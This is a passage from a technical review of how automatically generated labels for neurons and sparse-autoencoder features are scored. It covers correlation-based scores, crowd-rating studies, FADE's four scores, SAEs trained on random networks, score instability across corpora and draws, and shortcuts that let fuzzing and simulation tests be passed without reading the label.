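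Correlation did best, with an average rank of 1.6 across the models and datasets. The same formula with top-and-random sampling got 0.66 instead of 0.88, so the choice of inputs alone made a large difference. Scores that use the size of each activation tended to do better than those that only count a unit as active or inactive, probably because no single cut-off suits every unit.

Precision did nearly as well as IoU here, although it had failed the missing-labels test. The second experiment was evidently less sensitive to labels that are too narrow. Cosine similarity changes considerably when a constant is added to all of a unit's activations, a weakness that neither experiment showed. Correlation is therefore the safest single choice among the scores tested, provided the inputs are a fair sample.

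### Generated inputs

Several methods, such as CoSy for pictures and SASC for text, use a model to generate inputs from a label and then test the label on them. These tests guarantee examples of a rare concept, but they give an incomplete concept vector. In a test of the label "dog", for example, the generated pictures count as dogs and the ordinary photographs used for comparison count as not dogs, even if some show a dog.

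In effect, the test starts with missing labels, because nobody had checked some of the photographs. A score that penalised missing labels would therefore penalise a correct label, so these methods use scores that mostly ignore missing labels, such as the difference in mean activation. As a result, like SASC, they cannot reliably detect a label that is too narrow.

Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing on generated inputs and also measuring recall on ordinary ones, as Huang and colleagues did. Another remedy is to have a model check every input for the concept, including the ordinary ones, so that the concept vector is complete.

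### Human ratings over the whole activation range

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) published the final version of their crowd study of vision units in *Beyond Top Activations*. They now estimate that the workers' error rate is about 23 percent and that their two techniques together make the study about 40 times cheaper.

The first technique chooses which images to show. The correlation is an average over images of the product āᵢc̄ᵢ, where ā and c̄ are the activation and concept values after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Images with a large product matter most, so the best way to sample is in proportion to its size. The researchers don't know c̄ before anyone has rated the images, so they use SigLIP's estimate of it:

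q(x) = 0.8 q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 p(x).

q_SigLIP is the distribution based on SigLIP's estimate, and p gives every image the same probability. Each sampled image has weight p(x)/q(x), which corrects for the uneven sampling. The second term caps the weights at 5, so a single image that SigLIP misjudged cannot dominate the result. This technique reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

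The second technique combines the workers' answers by Bayes' rule. Suppose that a concept appears in 5 percent of images and each of three workers has a 23 percent chance of being wrong. If all three see the concept, the probability that it is present is

0.05 × 0.77³ / (0.05 × 0.77³ + 0.95 × 0.23³) = 0.66.

If only two of three raters see the concept in an image, the probability that it is present is 0.15. A majority vote would count it as present, just as it would if all three saw it. Combining the answers by probability cut the number of ratings needed per image to about a third.

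With both techniques, the study cost $2,160 instead of about $90,000. It tested one label per unit from each of five methods, for 100 units in a ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer. Three workers rated each of 180 images per label. Every label had only one concept or description, so Linear Explanations could not benefit from adding several concepts together. The table gives correlations averaged over the two networks. One analysis took the starting probability for Bayes' rule from SigLIP, and the other set it to 5 percent for every image.

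| Labelling method | Starting probability from SigLIP | Same starting probability for all images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| MAIA | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Linear Explanations came first in both analyses, but it had also used SigLIP to produce its labels. When SigLIP's estimates were left out of the scoring, the method's lead over CLIP-Dissect was small and no longer statistically significant. The evidence for fitting labels to all of a unit's activations is therefore weaker than the first column suggests, though the ranking is still consistent with that approach.

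MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect did no better than the simpler methods. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, this is because both methods concentrate on strongly activating images, which makes their labels too specific, and because the quality of their labels varies more from unit to unit. Describe-and-Dissect had clearly beaten CLIP-Dissect in earlier crowd ratings of top-activating images. The ranking of the methods thus depends on whether people see a unit's strongest activations or a sample of all its activations.

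Even the best correlations were low, at around 0.2. Scoring with SigLIP alone, without paid workers, had only about 15 percent more error than the human study, so a small budget may be better spent on an automatic test. Oikarinen and colleagues also think methods based on top-activating examples might do better on SAE features, which should have fewer unrelated meanings at lower activations.

### Separating the kinds of failure

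A single score cannot show what is wrong with a label. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, give each label four scores instead:

- **Clarity:** a language model writes texts that fit the label, and the program checks whether they activate the unit more than ordinary texts do.
- **Responsiveness:** a language model rates how clearly ordinary texts express the label, and the program checks whether the texts that do so activate the unit more than those that don't.
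- **Purity:** on the same rated texts, the program checks whether strong activations occur only where the label applies.
- **Faithfulness:** the program amplifies, reverses or removes the unit's activation and measures how much more often the model writes about the concept.

Purity is closest to recall as defined in this reference, because purity falls when the unit is strongly active on something the label does not cover.

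One unit responded to the expression "under someone's belt" but had the label "belt". Texts written from the label mostly failed to activate the unit, so clarity was low. Responsiveness and purity were high, probably because the sampled texts contained few ordinary belts. Another unit's label described its main concept, but purity was low because the unit also responded strongly to other things. A simulation score could be low in both cases, but it would not show that the first label needs to be narrower and the second wider.

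Puri and colleagues also examined Transluce's labels for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The 10% of labels with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. Transluce had trained its explainer on the labels with the best simulation scores, which were calculated mostly on top-activating texts. Selecting for high scores had favoured labels that miss part of what a neuron does, a fault that top-activating texts tend to hide.

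### SAEs trained on random networks

SAE researchers also use label scores to argue that an SAE has found the concepts a model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this inference on untrained networks in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

They trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of the same models. In the first, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained vectors for input and output tokens. The third was the model before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector in place of each token's usual one, so that even two occurrences of the same word had different vectors.

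A language model then labelled 100 features from each SAE, and the labels were scored by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance. In smaller models such as Pythia-70M, the random versions scored lower than the trained version. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in a one-layer model.

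The labels with these high scores may still be correct. A random network gives each token its own vector, and its later layers preserve much of that information. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active only on the word "stop", and the label "the word 'stop'" will accurately describe the text that activates it, even though the network has learned nothing.

Heap and colleagues found a difference between the trained and random models when they measured how many tokens activated each feature. They calculated the share of a feature's total activation that fell on each token, then the entropy of these shares. Entropy is zero if all the activation falls on one token and rises as the activation spreads over more. In the trained models, entropy increased from layer to layer, as expected if later features respond to more abstract things. In the random models, it tended to stay lower, because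 many features responded to only one or a few tokens.

They question the use of an average label score as evidence of learning, not whether SAEs can find more in trained models than in random ones. Earlier researchers had found that SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from board-game models after training. A comparison with a random network would show how much of the score requires a trained one, and the entropy measure would help to distinguish an SAE full of single-word features from one with more varied features.

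### The corpus and the draw of examples

Average scores also serve to compare one SAE design with another. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much the scores change when the SAE stays the same but the test changes. They used about 250 features for each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied four things:

- the corpus, which was The Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub
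- the random draw of activating examples from a corpus
- the explainer, which was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording of the label, which they paraphrased without changing its meaning

They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features).

The second variance is how much one feature's score changes from test to test. An ICC near 1 means the features keep their relative scores, and one near 0 means a feature's score on one test is almost no help in predicting its score on the next. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. The table gives the ICC for Pythia-160M, then Apertus-8B. Purity here is a score like the one in FADE.

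| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores were largely stable when an explanation was paraphrased, as they should be. Fuzzing scores were not, even though fuzzing had agreed best with human ratings in the study by Paulo and colleagues. Drawing a different sample of examples from the same corpus almost completely changed the ranking of features by simulation and purity scores.

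The ICC can also be low when all the features are about equally easy to label, because there is then little real difference to detect. Either way, a single test is not a reliable way to pick out the "best" features. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as little as two random lists would, or less. Two random lists of ten from 250 features share 10 × 10 / 250 = 0.4 features on average.

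Averages over many features hide changes in the scores of individual features. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four corpora, while the ranking of individual features changed. Similarity between labels does not reveal these changes either, since it stayed high when scores changed a lot.

The corpus results are harder to interpret than those for the draw. A feature that responds to programming terms should score differently on GitHub and Wikipedia, and that difference reflects what the feature responds to. Van der Ben and colleagues answer that scores were also unstable between The Pile and C4, which they regard as two similar collections of general text. But The Pile contains many kinds of document, including code, so specialised features may explain some of this difference too. Whether the cause is specialised features or unstable scoring,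 a feature's score depends on the probing dataset, much as the patterns in BERT's top sentences did.

These effects were larger than those of the SAE's design. On Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 59 percent of the variance in simulation scores, and the design for less than 7 percent. The design had its largest effect on detection scores for Apertus-8B, where it accounted for 11 percent of the variance and the corpus for 50 percent. The comparison covered only three designs, so a very different one might have a larger effect. A design that looked better on one score often looked no better on another. On Pythia, the largest gap between two designs was 0.44 standard deviations, on simulation, but the same two differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing.

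### High scores without reading the label

Chen tested whether a scorer needs the label. The main evidence comes from the results of 1,001 earlier fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 SAE features that Chen picked at random from GPT-2 small. In each test, a language model had judged whether the marked tokens in short texts fitted the label.

The program that built these tests cut each activating text to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which put the most active token at the centre in 91.3 percent of these texts. In activating texts, the marks fell on strongly active tokens, so they almost always included the centre. In the other texts, the program chose which positions to mark without regard to the text, and the marks almost never included the centre.

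A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked needs neither the label nor the text. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given both. Inactive texts also had more marks than active ones, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9, and a rule that only counted marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969.

Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the program's code and had to infer which version had run. The centre rule, unlike the count rule, depends on the positions of the marks. If the marks in inactive texts had fallen at random positions instead, the centre rule would have scored 0.880, and it would not have beaten the language models on significantly more than half of the tests. The figure of 0.979 is therefore less certain than the finding that the marks revealed many of the answers.

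Chen also did not show that the language models had used this clue. A few texts had marks that pointed to the wrong answer. Each of the three judges examined still accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating texts with no mark at the centre, and rejected all five inactive texts that had one. These texts are too few to settle the question, and the judges may have made some use of the number of marks, since they did better on features where the count rule also did better. In the control in Heap and colleagues' study, fuzzing scores stayed near chance, so if its texts contained similar clues, the judge cannot have relied on them much.

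The clue differs in other programs. In longer texts for Gemma features, the strongest token could be anywhere, and the centre rule scored only 0.552. Counting marks still scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models, though on only 12 features. The version of Delphi that Chen examined always marked the same position in inactive texts. It had also shown the explainer 10 of the 50 examples it used to test each label, so a label could score higher by fitting those particular texts.

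OpenAI's simulation scores for GPT-2 neurons have a related weakness. Chen's rule predicts activity throughout a neuron's five top-activating texts and none elsewhere. On 400 neurons it scored 0.227, against 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. The rule needs only the order of the texts, because OpenAI's files list those five first. Chen chose it after seeing the data, and GPT-4 could not have used the order of the texts because it had not seen it.

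The rule works because correlation over all tokens combines two abilities, finding the right texts and finding the right tokens within them:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂.

Here r_w is the correlation within texts, and r_b is the correlation between the average true and predicted activations of each text. The square of η is the share of the variation in true activations that lies between texts, and η̂ is defined the same way for the predictions. A rule that predicts one value for a whole text has η̂ = 1, so the first term disappears and the rule's score can be as high as η. For these neurons, η averaged 0.288. A score of 0.2 could therefore come from knowing only which texts activate the neuron, not which words.

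Labels still carry information. Chen scored the same 400 neurons with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. Jev scored 0.197 with GPT-4's labels, but 0.017 when Chen gave each neuron another neuron's label. For 49 of the SAE features, Chen also cut new texts from ordinary web pages so that the strongest token fell at a random position. A rule that always chose the centre now scored 0.003. Jev scored 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, while an open Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

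For 44 of the 49 features, Jev's scores were lower on these texts than on Neuronpedia's, but the new texts were also longer and had a different mix of active and inactive examples. The two sets of scores ranked the features similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73, so Chen did not find that the clue had changed which features looked best. Chen proposes removing the clue from fuzzing by choosing the marks in inactive texts from the same distribution as those in active texts, but has not yet built such a test. Until then, a fuzzing score is easier to interpret beside the score of the best rule that ignores the label.
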